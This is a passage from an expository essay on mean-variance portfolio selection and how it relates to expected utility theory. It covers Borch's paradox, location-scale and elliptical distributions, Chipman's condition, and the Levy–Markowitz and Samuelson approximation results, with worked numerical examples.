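Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection*, object to these ties. In one of their examples, taken from Maccheroni and colleagues, one gamble pays 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and another pays 1, 2, 3 or 5. With k = 1, the variance penalty gives the worse gamble a higher score, 1.25 against 0.56. The monotone rule caps the payoffs of both at 2.5, so it ranks them equally. Wang and colleagues require each extra dollar to add at least some fraction of its expected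 value, however high the payoff already is. If the fraction is one half, the free ticket is worth about 0.53, and the chance of a million about 5,000. But the investor has to choose the fraction in advance, and the mean and variance are no help in choosing it.

The repairs sometimes make no difference to an investor who trades continuously. Wang and colleagues find, as earlier studies had, that the variance penalty and the monotone rule lead to the same best strategy if prices move without sudden jumps. Černý and colleagues give the intuition using a closely related rule, under which the investor holds less of the risky assets as wealth approaches the ceiling and none above it. If prices can't jump, wealth never passes the ceiling, so there is no excess for a cap to remove.

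### Two separate demands

The monotone rule is close to expected utility in one respect. Černý and colleagues show that we can get the variance penalty by letting the investor split a gamble W into a sure amount η and a remainder W − η. The sure amount counts at face value, and the remainder counts by its expected quadratic utility, so the total is

η + E[g(W − η)], where g(x) = x − kx².

The best choice of η is the mean of W, which gives μ − kσ². The utility function g peaks at 1/(2k), so the harmful region always begins 1/(2k) above the mean. The monotone rule follows in the same way if g stays flat after its peak instead of falling. Černý, Ruf and Schweizer (2026), in *Cash-invariant hull representation of divergence preferences*, extend this result to a wider family of rules. Under these rules, the investor values a gamble by its worst expected value under alternative probabilities, with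 a penalty for probabilities far from the original ones. They find "no conceptual gap" between these rules and expected utility combined with a free choice of the sure amount.

That freedom is still enough to violate the independence axiom, because the best sure amount differs from gamble to gamble. In the earlier choice between a sure 12 and an even chance of 0 or 40, no payoff is more than 25 above the mean, so the cap never applies. Under the monotone rule, the person would still pay to avoid settling the choice by a coin toss. Capping the payoffs restores the preference for more money but doesn't change the conflict with independence.

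Quadratic utility has the opposite defect. It satisfies independence but falls beyond its peak, so past that point an investor would prefer less money. Preferences can therefore meet either requirement while violating the other.

Borch's paradox limits how much Markowitz's 1959 statement helps a defender of the mean-variance rule. A defender who denies that rationality requires the independence axiom can dismiss a conflict with expected utility, but this does not answer Borch, whose lotteries involve no probability mixtures or utilities, only the judgement that 45 is better than 25. The defender can restrict the rule to gambles where no payoff is too far above the mean, or adopt a rule that never penalises a higher payoff, which requires more information about a gamble than its mean and variance.

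## Return distributions on which the two rules agree

Mean and variance also determine expected utility when all the available gambles have the same shape. Quadratic utility makes the two rules agree by restricting the investor's tastes, but this condition leaves tastes almost unrestricted.

Suppose every portfolio an investor can buy leaves them with wealth of the form μ + σZ. Here Z is a random number with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and it has the same distribution for every portfolio. Z may follow the bell curve, but it could also be lopsided or take only two values. Statisticians call such a set of distributions a location-scale family, because its members differ only in their position and their spread. Once the shape of Z is known, μ and σ fix every probability, so expected utility depends on nothing else:

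V(σ, μ) = E[u(μ + σZ)].

If u is increasing, a higher μ means more money whatever value Z takes, so V rises with μ. If u is also concave, V falls as σ rises. Compare two portfolios with a mean of 50, one with a standard deviation of 10 and the other with a standard deviation of 20. For each value of Z, the first pays an amount halfway between 50 and the payoff of the second. Because u is concave, the utility of that amount is at least the average of u(50) and the utility of the second portfolio's payoff. The first portfolio's expected utility is then at least the average of u(50) and the second's expected utility. A risk-averse person likes a sure 50 at least as much as the second portfolio, so they also like the first portfolio at least as much as the second.

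For these return distributions, every risk-averse investor who maximizes expected utility has a best portfolio on the efficient frontier, though different investors will choose different portfolios.

### Tobin's investor

James Tobin used this approach to explain why anyone holds cash when bonds pay interest. In *Liquidity Preference as Behavior Towards Risk* (1958), an investor divides a sum between cash, which earns nothing, and consols, government bonds that pay interest forever but whose price may rise or fall. If a share y goes into consols with an interest rate r, the portfolio's mean return is yr and its standard deviation is y times the standard deviation of the bond's price change. Mean return therefore rises in proportion to standard deviation.

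Eleven years before Borch's paradox, Tobin conceded that indifference curves over mean and standard deviation "do not necessarily exist". He justified them by assuming either that utility is quadratic or that the investor thinks of price changes in terms of a two-parameter family of distributions, such as the normal distribution or a range of equally likely gains and losses.

On a graph of μ against σ, the curves derived in the second way slope upwards and get steeper. If two portfolios are equally good, the portfolio at the point halfway between them is better, because for each value of Z it pays the average of their payoffs. The curves are also flat where σ is zero, so the first small amount of risk barely lowers the expected utility of a person with a smooth utility function. Tobin's investor therefore always buys some consols if they pay interest. Tobin called such people diversifiers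 and contrasted them with "plungers", whose curves are straight or bend the other way, and who put everything into cash or everything into consols. He showed that no risk-averse person with curves derived from expected utility is a plunger.

### Normal returns and exponential utility

The best-known case combines normal returns with the utility function

u(x) = 1 − e^(−κx), with κ greater than zero.

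Exponential utility has the same absolute risk aversion, κ, at every level of wealth. Whelan (2026), in *Expected Utility Maximization and the Optimal Portfolio of Risky Assets*, traces its combination with normally distributed returns to a 1956 article by Freund, who noticed that it gives the same optimisation problem as a mean-variance model.

To find the expected utility, we need the average of e^(−κx) when x = μ + σZ and Z is normal. The bell curve is proportional to e^(−z²/2), so the exponent to average over is −κμ − κσz − z²/2. Completing the square turns this into

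−½(z + κσ)² − κμ + κ²σ²/2.

The first term is just a bell curve with its centre moved to −κσ, and the area under it is unchanged. The average is therefore e^(−κμ + κ²σ²/2). A sure amount c is as good as the gamble if e^(−κc) equals this, which gives the certainty equivalent

c = μ − κσ²/2.

This is the variance penalty with k = κ/2. An investor who scores normal gambles by μ − 0.02σ² ranks them the same way as an expected utility maximiser with κ = 0.04. Both investors value a normal gamble with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 20 at 20 − 0.02 × 400 = 12.

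The two rules can disagree when returns are not normally distributed. An even chance of 0 or 40 has the same mean and variance as before, so the variance penalty again gives 12, but someone with exponential utility and κ = 0.04 values it at about 12.73. They would also take the free lottery ticket with a 1 per cent chance of 100, which is worth about 0.25 to them, although its value under the variance penalty is −0.98.

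Normal returns don't suit every utility function. Under a normal distribution, wealth has some chance of falling below zero, where a logarithm has no value. Boyle and Conniffe point out in *Compatibility of Expected Utility and µ/σ Approaches to Risk* that logarithmic utility therefore has no expected value when returns are normal. The same is true of power functions such as √x. An investor with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility function needs another family of distributions.

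### Feldstein's objection

In many models, income and wealth can't fall below zero, and economists often describe them with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the amount is normally distributed. This distribution has two parameters, so its mean and standard deviation determine it completely. Tobin had written as if the two rules would agree for any two-parameter family. Feldstein (1969), in *Mean-Variance Analysis in the Theory of Liquidity Preference and Portfolio Selection*, tested this for a person with logarithmic utility who faces lognormal gambles.

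For such a gamble, the certainty equivalent is

c = μ²/√(μ² + σ²).

Expected utility rises with μ and falls with σ, as a mean-variance rule requires. But the indifference curves get steeper only while σ is less than μ/√2. The curve of gambles worth a sure 100 bends upwards until it reaches a mean of about 122 and a standard deviation of about 87, then flattens. Tobin's proof fails here because lognormal distributions don't all have the same shape. Their skewness, the third central moment divided by σ³, is about 0.6 when σ is a fifth of the mean and 4 when σ equals the mean.

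An investor who looks for the best portfolio where an indifference curve touches the frontier can miss it if the curve flattens. Elton and Gruber returned to the lognormal case in 1974 and didn't think the problem significant, but Boyle and Conniffe show that a straight frontier can touch a curve and later cross it. For example, suppose the frontier is a line of lognormal gambles, μ = 100 + 0.3σ. The line touches an indifference curve at a standard deviation of about 44, where the gamble is worth a sure 105.5. Farther along the line, the gamble with a standard deviation of 1,000 and a mean of 400 is worth about 149. Both gambles are efficient, but the investor who looks for the point of contact picks the worse one.

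Feldstein illustrated his objection with one risky asset and one safe one, and several economists replied that the objection doesn't apply there. An investor who puts a share y into the risky asset gets a sure amount plus y times the same random return. Changing y only shifts and stretches that one distribution, so all the attainable portfolios belong to a location-scale family, whatever the asset's distribution. Feldstein's curves compare lognormal gambles of different shapes, which this investor never has to choose between. The reply also applies to Tobin's main example, which had one risky asset too.

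In 1987 the economist Jack Meyer made this the general condition for agreement, requiring only that the gambles in a particular decision be shifted and stretched versions of one another. A firm that must fix its output before it knows the price meets the condition, because its profit is the unknown price times its output, minus a known cost. Meyer also related the shape of the curves to the person's attitude to risk. If absolute risk aversion falls with wealth, for example, the curves get flatter at higher means. Boyle and Conniffe nevertheless expect the condition to hold in only a limited number of applied problems. With several risky assets, the condition is much more demanding.

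### Several risky assets

Suppose two independent shares can each gain or lose up to 100, with every amount in that range equally likely. Combining either share with cash gives a flat distribution. Holding half of each gives a triangular one, because the extremes occur only when both shares do very well or both do very badly. The half-and-half portfolio has a standard deviation of about 40.8, as does a portfolio with 71 per cent in one share and the rest in cash, which can lose at most 71. Someone with logarithmic utility and savings of 120 would value the first portfolio at 112.0 and the second at 112.4, while every mean-variance rule ranks them equally. The difference is small, but it shows that the two rules do not agree exactly.

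Jointly normal returns avoid this trouble, since every weighted sum of them is also normal. In 1983, Owen and Rabinovitch's *On the Class of Elliptical Distributions and Their Applications* and Chamberlain's *A characterization of the distributions that imply mean-variance utility functions* established that a much larger class, the elliptical distributions, also avoids it. These distributions are named for their lines of equal probability, which are ellipses, as they are for normal returns.

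One way to produce such returns is to let all shares have calm and turbulent years together. Suppose returns are jointly normal, except that in one year out of ten every deviation from the mean is three times as large. A portfolio with a standard deviation of s in calm years then has one of 3s in turbulent years and about 1.34s overall. These ratios are the same for every portfolio, so all portfolios have return distributions of the same shape, with fat tails. A result more than four standard deviations below the mean occurs about once in 270 years, compared with about once in 32,000 under a normal distribution. Mean and variance still determine expected utility, provided it exists. If each share had its turbulent years at different times, diversifying would thin the tails as well as lower the variance, and the two rules would no longer agree.

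### Skewed returns

Skewed returns don't always rule out mean-variance analysis, though many people concluded that they do because elliptical distributions are symmetric. *Justifying Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection when Asset Returns Are Skewed* (Schuhmacher, Kohrs and Auer, 2021) shows that if investors can also hold a risk-free asset, mean and variance determine the distribution of every portfolio if and only if returns follow a specific "skew-elliptical" distribution.

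Suppose, for example, that the safe rate is 2 per cent and each share returns 2 per cent, plus its own risk premium times a common factor F, plus elliptical noise that doesn't depend on F. F averages 1 and can have any skewness. A portfolio whose premiums average 5 per cent then returns 2 + 5F plus noise, with a mean of 7. Any other portfolio with a mean of 7 must also have a premium of 5, and so the same exposure to F. If its variance is the same too, its noise has the same spread, and the two portfolios have identical distributions. If its variance is lower, the only difference is that it has less noise, so every risk-averse person prefers it.

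The model works only because exposure to the skewed factor is proportional to the premium. If two shares had the same premium but one was more exposed to F, investors could build portfolios with equal means and variances but different skewness. *Portfolio Selection and Asset Pricing* studies that more general case, in which securities have different exposures to a single skewed factor and investors need three funds, one of them for the skewness. Mencía and Sentana (2008), in *Multivariate location-scale mixtures of normals and mean-variance-skewness portfolio allocation*, likewise find a broad family of returns in which a portfolio's distribution depends on its mean, variance and skewness, the last of which Markowitz had tied to gambling in 1952.

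The result of Schuhmacher and colleagues also depends on the budget constraint, which requires the shares of wealth in the safe and risky assets to add up to one. They distinguish their work from Chamberlain's by this constraint. If an investor could add any sure sum to a portfolio for free, the portfolio's mean would no longer determine its exposure to F.

*Rehabilitating Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection* (2023), a nontechnical account of the same distribution, adds that under some mild requirements, many ways of trading return against risk besides expected utility lead to the same best portfolios as mean-variance analysis. With returns like these, a person who rejects the expected utility maxim can still have good reason to choose a portfolio on the frontier.

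### Chipman's condition

Even when all returns are normal, not every reasonable-looking set of indifference curves comes from a utility function. In 1973 the economist John Chipman found the condition that a set must satisfy to come from one.

Take a normal gamble with mean μ and add a small independent fair bet to win or lose h. The mean stays the same and the variance rises by h². Expected utility becomes the average of what it would be at the means μ + h and μ − h. That average differs from the original value by about ½h² times the second derivative of V with respect to μ, which measures how sharply V bends. The small bet isn't itself normal, but a small normal risk with the same variance has the same effect to this order, and adding it keeps the gamble normal. Each unit of extra variance therefore changes V by half the second derivative. Expressed in terms of the standard deviation, this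 is Chipman's condition:

(1/σ) ∂V/∂σ = ∂²V/∂μ².

This equation is the heat equation, which describes how heat spreads along a rod. The utility function u corresponds to the initial temperatures and variance to time, so more variance smooths u as more time smooths the temperatures. Chipman also required |u(x)| to stay below a·exp(bx²) for some positive a and b, so that the average of u exists. *Mean variance preferences and the heat equation* (Bardsley, 1993) gives a simple proof and a generalisation that don't rely on normality.

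We can rescale the variance penalty μ − kσ² without changing its ranking by applying an increasing function to its scores. The rescaled score −e^(−2k(μ − kσ²)) satisfies the condition exactly, and it again corresponds to exponential utility.

Now score normal gambles by μ − kσ, the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Let V = h(μ − kσ), where h is any smooth increasing function. The condition becomes

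−k h′(μ − kσ)/σ = h″(μ − kσ).

With k = 0.4, a gamble with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 10 scores 0, and so does one with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 20. The right-hand side is the same for both gambles because it depends only on the score. The left-hand side is twice as large for the first gamble as for the second, so the equation can hold for both only if h′ is zero at a score of 0. The same argument applies at every score, so h would have to be constant and could not rank gambles. Therefore, no rescaling of μ − kσ is the expected value of a utility function.

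This investor is one of Tobin's plungers. If consols yield 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 20, an investor who maximises μ − 0.2σ holds only consols, and one who maximises μ − 0.3σ holds only cash. Both choices are efficient. In the earlier example with two risky assets, A and B, maximising μ − 0.4σ puts 40 per cent in B, as does maximising expected exponential utility with κ = 0.04. Arbitrary curves that favour a higher mean and a lower spread therefore lead to the same frontier as expected utility, but the chosen point may respond to new opportunities in ways that no risk-averse utility function allows.

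Yaari's theory of choice allows an investor to penalize expected tail loss, which for normal returns can lead to ranking portfolios by μ − kσ. The average of the worst 5 per cent of results from a normal return is μ − 2.06σ, so an investor who adds 0.24 times that average to the mean ranks normal portfolios by μ − 0.4σ. Chipman's condition therefore identifies the curves that come from expected utility, but some curves that fail it have another foundation.

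Borch's paradox also does not apply to normally distributed gambles. One normal gamble first-order stochastically dominates another only if it has the same standard deviation and a higher mean, so the two cannot lie on the same upward-sloping indifference curve. According to Johnstone and Lindley, Haim Levy showed that, for normal distributions, the mean-variance criterion coincides with second-order stochastic dominance, the ranking on which all risk-averse expected utility maximisers agree.

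### Mixtures of normal gambles

The independence axiom is about probability mixtures, and a probability mixture of two normal gambles is usually not normal. Suppose a coin toss decides between two normal gambles with means of −20 and 20, each with a standard deviation of 10. The resulting distribution has two humps, a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 22.4, and μ − κσ²/2 gives the wrong value for it for anyone with exponential utility. Johnstone and Lindley consider it self-defeating to admit only normal gambles, because tossing a coin to choose between two of them can produce a gamble that isn't normal.

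Chipman and, in 1977, David Baron answered that a risk-averse investor gains nothing by tossing a coin to choose between assets. If two assets can be bought in any amounts, holding both in given proportions is at least as good for this investor as choosing one at random with those proportions as the probabilities. Bernoulli's merchant, who splits his goods between two ships, is an example. If returns are jointly normal, the return on the combined portfolio is normal too. Investors can therefore leave random choices between assets out of the comparison without losing anything.

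Chipman and Baron argued from concave utility, but people who reject the maxim and choose by mean and variance can give the same reply. The two ways of combining the assets have the same mean, and the portfolio mix never has the higher variance. A mean-variance score still violates the independence axiom, but an investor picking shares rarely faces the choices in which it does.

Some shares are already mixtures, though. Johnstone and Lindley give the example of a firm whose cash flows depend on a lawsuit. If its return averages 20 per cent after a win and −20 per cent after a defeat, its shares are the two-humped gamble. Investors can't buy the better alternative, half of a firm that has won and half of one that has lost. Johnstone and Lindley add that, on a thoroughly subjective view of probability, every share is such a mixture, because the investor is unsure which of many distributions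 applies. The Chipman–Baron reply covers mixtures that investors create by tossing a coin, and it can't justify assuming that returns on the assets on the market are normal to begin with.

### How real returns behave

Actual returns are not normally distributed. Whelan writes that they show skewness and fat tails at any holding period an ordinary investor would use. *CAPM and Option Pricing With Elliptically Contoured Distributions* reports that empirical studies have repeatedly found the normal distribution inappropriate, and it uses elliptical distributions because they allow extreme results to occur with realistic frequency.

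Fat tails alone don't make the two rules disagree, but they make the mean-variance rule harder to apply. An investor has to estimate means and covariances, and a few extreme years can distort the estimates. Kan and Lassance (2024), in *Optimal Portfolio Choice*, find that portfolios calculated from past data perform worse on later data when returns have fat tails than when returns are normal. They conclude that investors should put less into such portfolios, and more into the risk-free asset, than they would under formulas that assume normal returns.

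The evidence on skewness is more favourable to agreement between the two rules than the older view suggests. Schuhmacher and colleagues couldn't reject their skew-elliptical distribution for typical portfolios of common stocks or for popular alternative investments. This doesn't show that returns follow it, because rare events supply much of the skewness and any sample contains few of them. *Do We Need Higher-Order Comoments to Enhance Mean-Variance Portfolios?* adds a non-elliptical term to a model of stock returns and finds only weak evidence that it is worth including. Leaving it out gave more robust estimates and better results on new data, particularly during market turmoil. That favours the mean-variance rule in practice, though the term may be real but too hard to estimate to be useful.

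The holding period also changes the shape of the return distribution. Suppose a volatile share either gains 50 per cent or loses 30 per cent each year, with equal probability. Over one year the distribution is symmetric around a gain of 10 per cent. Over ten years, an investment of 100 grows to an average of about 259, but five good years and five bad ones leave 128, and about 62 per cent of the possible sequences end below the average. Farago and Hjalmarsson (2021), in *Long-Horizon Stock Returns Are Positively Skewed*, find that under reasonable assumptions compounding makes returns positively skewed beyond about five years, for both single stocks and portfolios. The size of the effect depends mainly on volatility in each period, so low-volatility and high-volatility portfolios end up with differently shaped distributions. As a result, two portfolios that meet the location-scale condition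 over one year will generally not meet it over ten.

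## Mean and variance as an approximation to expected utility

Few investors have quadratic utility, and real returns only roughly fit the distributions that guarantee exact agreement between the mean-variance and expected utility rules. Markowitz's own link between the two requires only that some function of mean and variance come close to expected utility over the returns a portfolio is likely to have. In his Nobel lecture, he said the crucial question was whether an investor who acts only on mean and variance could still achieve almost the maximum expected utility.

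### Replacing a logarithm with a parabola

In chapter 6 of the 1959 book, Markowitz recommends that long-run investors maximise the expected logarithm of 1 + R, where R is the portfolio's return as a fraction (0.3 for a gain of 30 per cent). He then compares the logarithm with a simple quadratic at various returns. For the quadratic R − ½R², the comparison looks like this:

| Return | ln(1 + R) | R − ½R² |
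|---|---|---|
| −80% | −1.609 | −1.120 |
| −40% | −0.511 | −0.480 |
| −30% | −0.357 | −0.345 |
| −10% | −0.105 | −0.105 |
| 10% | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| 30% | 0.262 | 0.255 |
| 50% | 0.405 | 0.375 |
| 100% | 0.693 | 0.500 |

Markowitz told Morningstar Advisor that the quadratic and the logarithm are very close for returns between a loss of 30 or 40 per cent and a gain of 40 or 50 per cent. If a portfolio's returns rarely fall outside that range, the average of the quadratic, which depends only on mean and variance, must be close to the average of the logarithm.

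The same method works for any smooth utility function U. Taylor's theorem lets us replace a smooth curve near a chosen point with the parabola that has the same height, slope and curvature there. If the point is a return of zero,

U(R) ≈ U(0) + U′(0)R + ½U″(0)R².

Let E be the mean return and V its variance. The average of R² is V + E², so

expected utility ≈ U(0) + U′(0)E + ½U″(0)(V + E²).

We can call this the zero-centred formula. If we choose the point E instead, the slope term disappears because the average distance from the mean is zero. This gives the mean-centred formula,

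expected utility ≈ U(E) + ½U″(E)V.

For logarithmic utility, the zero-centred formula becomes E − ½(V + E²) and the mean-centred formula becomes ln(1 + E) − ½V/(1 + E)². Two coin tosses, each with a mean return of 10 per cent, show how accurate both approximations are.

| Coin toss | Exact expected utility | Zero-centred | Mean-centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 30% or lose 10% | 0.0785 | 0.0750 | 0.0788 |
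| Gain 100% or lose 80% | −0.458 | −0.310 | −0.239 |

Under logarithmic utility, the first toss is as good as a sure gain of 8.17 per cent. The zero-centred formula gives 7.79 per cent and the mean-centred formula gives 8.20. The second toss is as bad as a sure loss of 37 per cent, but the formulas give losses of only 27 and 21 per cent. They understate the loss because they approximate the logarithm with a parabola, which stays finite as the loss approaches 100 per cent, while the logarithm falls without limit.

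The zero-centred formula is the expected value of one fixed quadratic utility function, so it obeys the independence axiom, but it has the usual defect that utility falls beyond a certain gain, here 100 per cent. The mean-centred formula fits a new parabola around each portfolio's mean, so it violates independence slightly. For logarithmic utility, however, it always rises with the mean and falls with the variance. The same is true for any risk-averse investor whose absolute risk aversion falls with wealth, so for these investors the portfolio with the highest mean-centred score is always on the efficient frontier.

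Borch's paradox still applies to both formulas, but only for very large prizes. For someone with savings w and logarithmic utility, the variance penalty with k = 1/(2w) approximates expected utility when stakes are small. The score μ − 0.02σ², which rejected a free 1 per cent chance of winning 100, therefore suits someone with savings of 25, for whom the prize would be a 400 per cent gain. Someone with savings of 100 should value the ticket at 0.70, and the mean-centred formula gives 0.51. This formula rejects a small free chance of a prize only if the prize is more than about twice the investor's savings. Aivazian, Callen and Krinsky, in *Mean-Variance Utility Functions and the Demand for Risky Assets*, credit Levy and Markowitz with resurrecting mean-variance analysis from "the limbo into which it was placed" by Borch and others.

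### Levy and Markowitz's test

In 1959 Markowitz tested the approximation on the nine or ten securities in his main example and found that he could estimate a portfolio's expected utility quite well from its mean and variance. Young and Trent reached a similar result for logarithmic utility in 1969, using many more historical returns. Haim Levy and Markowitz then tested a range of utility functions in *Approximating Expected Utility by a Function of Mean and Variance* (1979).

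They treated each historical record as if it were a probability distribution. If a fund had returned 12, −5 and 20 per cent in three years, for example, each of those returns would get a probability of one third. For every record they calculated the average utility, and then an approximation that used only the record's mean and variance. Finally, they calculated the correlation between the two sets of numbers. Markowitz gives these results for ln(1 + R):

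| Returns | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Annual, 149 investment companies | 0.997 |
| Annual, 19 random portfolios of five or six shares | 0.998 |
| Monthly, 97 single shares | 0.995 |
| Annual, 97 single shares | 0.880 |

The single shares stood in for portfolios with unusually variable returns. The approximation was least accurate for their annual returns, as we would expect from the coin tosses, but it was accurate again for portfolios of only five or six shares.

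Levy and Markowitz also tested the power functions (1 + R)ᵃ, with a between 0.1 and 0.9, and the exponential functions −e^(−b(1 + R)), with b between 0.1 and 10. For the investment companies, the correlation was at least 0.997 for every function except the three most strongly curved exponentials. It fell to 0.949 for b = 3, to 0.855 for b = 5 and to 0.447 for b = 10.

The functions that passed all describe fairly risk-tolerant investors. Economists often measure attitudes to risk by relative risk aversion, which is absolute risk aversion multiplied by wealth. It is 1 for the logarithm, 1 − a for the power functions, and b for the exponentials at a return of zero. Every function with a correlation of 0.997 or more therefore has a relative risk aversion of 1 or less at a return of zero. Whelan considers values of 2 to 3 more realistic, so the 1979 test left out many plausible investors.

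### The blank check

Levy and Markowitz replied that few if any investors would find the utility function with b = 10 appealing, although the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern allow it. A person with this function would rather have a sure 10 per cent return than a coin toss between no change and a gain of, say, a billion per cent, because exponential utility has a ceiling, which the person has nearly reached already. The sure return has a utility of −e^(−11), or about −0.000017, while the coin toss has an expected utility of about half of −e^(−10), or −0.000023.

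In 1994 Markowitz, Reid and Tew turned this into a measure, the "value of a blank check", which is the sure return that is as good as the toss. For the exponential functions it is (ln 2)/b, or 7 per cent for b = 10, 14 per cent for b = 5 and 23 per cent for b = 3. For the logarithm it has no limit. They also surveyed people to find a plausible range for this value.

Someone who turned down a free coin toss for unlimited wealth in favour of a sure 7 per cent return would be very odd, and probably so would someone who did it for 23 per cent. But the reply concerns enormous gains, while the approximation fails because the utility function curves sharply over ordinary returns. An investor could be very cautious about losing 20 per cent and still want the coin toss, for example if their utility function followed the exponential up to a gain of 50 per cent and then kept rising like a logarithm.

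A better defence is that mean and variance may be enough for such investors if they use a different formula. As shown earlier, exponential utility ranks normally distributed returns exactly by E − bV/2. For a normal return with a mean of 10 per cent and a standard deviation of 20 per cent, and with b = 10, the certainty equivalent is −10 per cent. The mean-centred formula gives about −1 per cent. The error comes from the parabola, since mean and variance contain all the information this investor needs.

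### Harder cases

Levy and Markowitz had compared a finite list of records, but an investor can choose among infinitely many portfolios and may find one for which the approximation is poor. They studied this problem with Yoram Kroll in *Mean‐Variance Versus Direct Utility Maximization* (1984), comparing the best portfolio on the efficient frontier with the one found by maximising expected utility directly. Their index is the efficient portfolio's gain in expected utility over a naive portfolio, divided by the gain from the portfolio that maximises expected utility. According to Whelan, the best efficient portfolio came close to the maximum expected utility.

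Rescaling the utility function does not affect this index, but the choice of naive portfolio does. Suppose the best portfolio has a utility of 8 and the efficient one 7.9. The index is 90 per cent if the naive portfolio has a utility of 7, and 98 per cent if it has a utility of 3. A comment on the article, *Mean-Variance Versus Direct Utility Maximization* (1985), similarly argued that the index solved the scaling problem but was itself arbitrary.

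In *Mean-Variance Approximations to Expected Logarithmic Utility*, Pulley used historical returns and found that the approximations were very good in all cases, often choosing virtually the same portfolio as maximizing expected logarithmic utility.

A short historical record may also contain no disaster. In 1995 Louis Ederington simulated 10,000 years of returns for each of 130 mutual funds, building each year from four of the fund's quarterly returns drawn at random. The simulated years included more extreme results than the actual record. Markowitz counts Ederington's findings among those that generally support the approximation. Markowitz later compared six ways of estimating expected logarithmic utility from mean and variance, using data that included the twentieth-century German and Japanese stock markets. Three did well, including the mean-centred formula, but the zero-centred formula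 did not.

The approximations also did quite well in Hlawitschka's (1994) study of portfolios of call options, although many people believe that options make mean-variance analysis inapplicable. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, so it can pay many times its cost or nothing at all. Each portfolio held ten calls and kept a tenth of the money in Treasury securities, so that the investor could never lose everything.

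Borrowing causes larger errors. Robert Grauer showed in 1986 that the approximations can do poorly for highly leveraged portfolios, which some theories of market prices allow. For example, suppose an investor borrows at no interest to hold four times their wealth in the coin toss that gains 30 or loses 10 per cent. They gain 120 or lose 40 per cent of their wealth. The expected logarithmic utility is 0.139, but the mean-centred formula gives 0.173 and the zero-centred formula gives 0.

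Otto Loistl attacked the whole approach in *The Erroneous Approximation of Expected Utility by Means of a Taylor's Series Expansion* (1976). Markowitz attributes the poor results to Loistl entering a gain of 30 per cent as R = 30 instead of R = 0.3. For R = 0.3, the logarithm of 1.3 is 0.262 and the parabola gives 0.255. For R = 30, the logarithm of 31 is 3.4 and the parabola gives −420, but R = 30 means a gain of 3,000 per cent, for which nobody had defended the approximation. Loistl returned to the question in *Does mean-variance portfoliomanagement deserve expected utility's approximative affirmation?* (2015), a year after Markowitz's review of the field appeared in the same journal.

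Most of these tests concern a single decision. In 2003, Markowitz and Erik van Dijk considered investors who trade repeatedly, with trading costs and changing odds. They replaced the derived utility function from Markowitz's 1959 book with a function of mean and variance. In problems small enough to solve exactly, the resulting strategy did nearly as well as the best possible one.

### Correlation or money lost?

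Correlation has a clear advantage as a test because the scale of utility is arbitrary and rescaling either set of numbers doesn't change the correlation. But an investor chooses one portfolio, and a correlation across 149 funds doesn't measure how good that portfolio will be.

Suppose five funds have certainty equivalents of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 8.5 per cent, and an approximation gives 2, 4, 6, 8.5 and 8. The correlation between the two sets of values is 0.99, but an investor who relies on the approximation chooses the fourth fund and loses half a percentage point of certainty equivalent, which is 500,000 dollars on a portfolio of 100 million. A low correlation can also be harmless, because an approximation that puts the funds in the right order leads to the right choice even if its numbers are far off.

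Paul Samuelson proposed comparing the certainty equivalents of two portfolios, the one that maximises expected utility and the one that the mean-variance approximation recommends. A portfolio's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that the investor values as much as the portfolio. Samuelson called the difference the "gratuitous dead weight loss". Kritzman (2014), in his review of *Risk-Return Analysis*, reports a calculation that he made with Cremers and Page in 2003 to answer Samuelson. They built portfolios from US stocks, foreign stocks, US bonds, private equity and real estate, three of which had clearly non-normal returns. On a portfolio of 100 million dollars, the loss was 50 dollars a month for an investor with logarithmic utility. It was 19 dollars for a more cautious investor, whose utility was 1 − 1/(1 + R), and 222 dollars for a bolder one, whose utility was the square root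 of 1 + R.

Even 222 dollars a month amounts to less than 0.003 per cent of the portfolio per year. For broad mixtures of asset classes like these, the approximation error is too small to matter. The figures do not include errors in estimating means and covariances.

### Samuelson's theorem on small risks

Samuelson had also given a theoretical reason for these good results in *The Fundamental Approximation Theorem of Portfolio Analysis in Terms of Means, Variances and Higher Moments* (1970). He considered what happens as all the risks in a market shrink together. Suppose an asset's return exceeds the safe rate by

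aσ² + σz,

where z is a random number with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The premium for holding the asset, aσ², shrinks along with its variance. Samuelson proved that, as σ approaches zero, the portfolio that maximises expected utility approaches the one that a quadratic approximation would choose. This holds whatever the shape of z, provided the distribution meets a condition that he called compactness.

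Take a = 1, a safe rate of zero and logarithmic utility. The simplest mean-variance formula, which divides the premium by the variance, always puts 100 per cent of the investor's wealth into the asset. Let z be 2 with a chance of 20 per cent and −½ otherwise, which makes the asset positively skewed, or let it be the mirror image of this. The best share of wealth to invest is then as follows:

| Standard deviation σ | Positively skewed asset | Negatively skewed asset |
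|---|---|---|
| 20% | 152% | 79% |
| 10% | 119% | 88% |
| 5% | 108% | 93% |
| 1% | 102% | 99% |

Mean and variance leave out a large difference between the two assets when σ is 20 per cent, but almost nothing when σ is 1 per cent.

Shorter holding periods usually make returns less variable, which helps to explain why Levy and Markowitz found that the approximation worked better for monthly share returns than for annual ones. But the theorem's compactness condition excludes some risks. If a share can lose half its value overnight, a shorter holding period makes that loss less likely but no smaller, so the distribution doesn't shrink as the theorem requires.

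The theorem also needs a smooth utility function, because a parabola cannot fit a kink, however small the risk. Suppose an investor minds each dollar lost twice as much as they value each dollar gained, so that their utility function has a kink at their present wealth. A coin toss for 10 dollars is then as bad as a sure loss of 2.50, while the earlier lottery ticket (a 1 per cent chance of gaining 99, otherwise losing 1) is as bad as a sure loss of about 0.50. Yet both gambles have a mean of zero, and their variances are almost equal, at 100 and 99. Dividing all the stakes by a thousand shrinks both losses by the same factor, so the coin toss remains about five times as bad.

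### Whelan's expansion around the safe asset

Samuelson's theorem does not show how close the approximation is at the risks investors face. Karl Whelan addressed this problem in two 2026 papers and also removed an inconsistency from the usual derivation.

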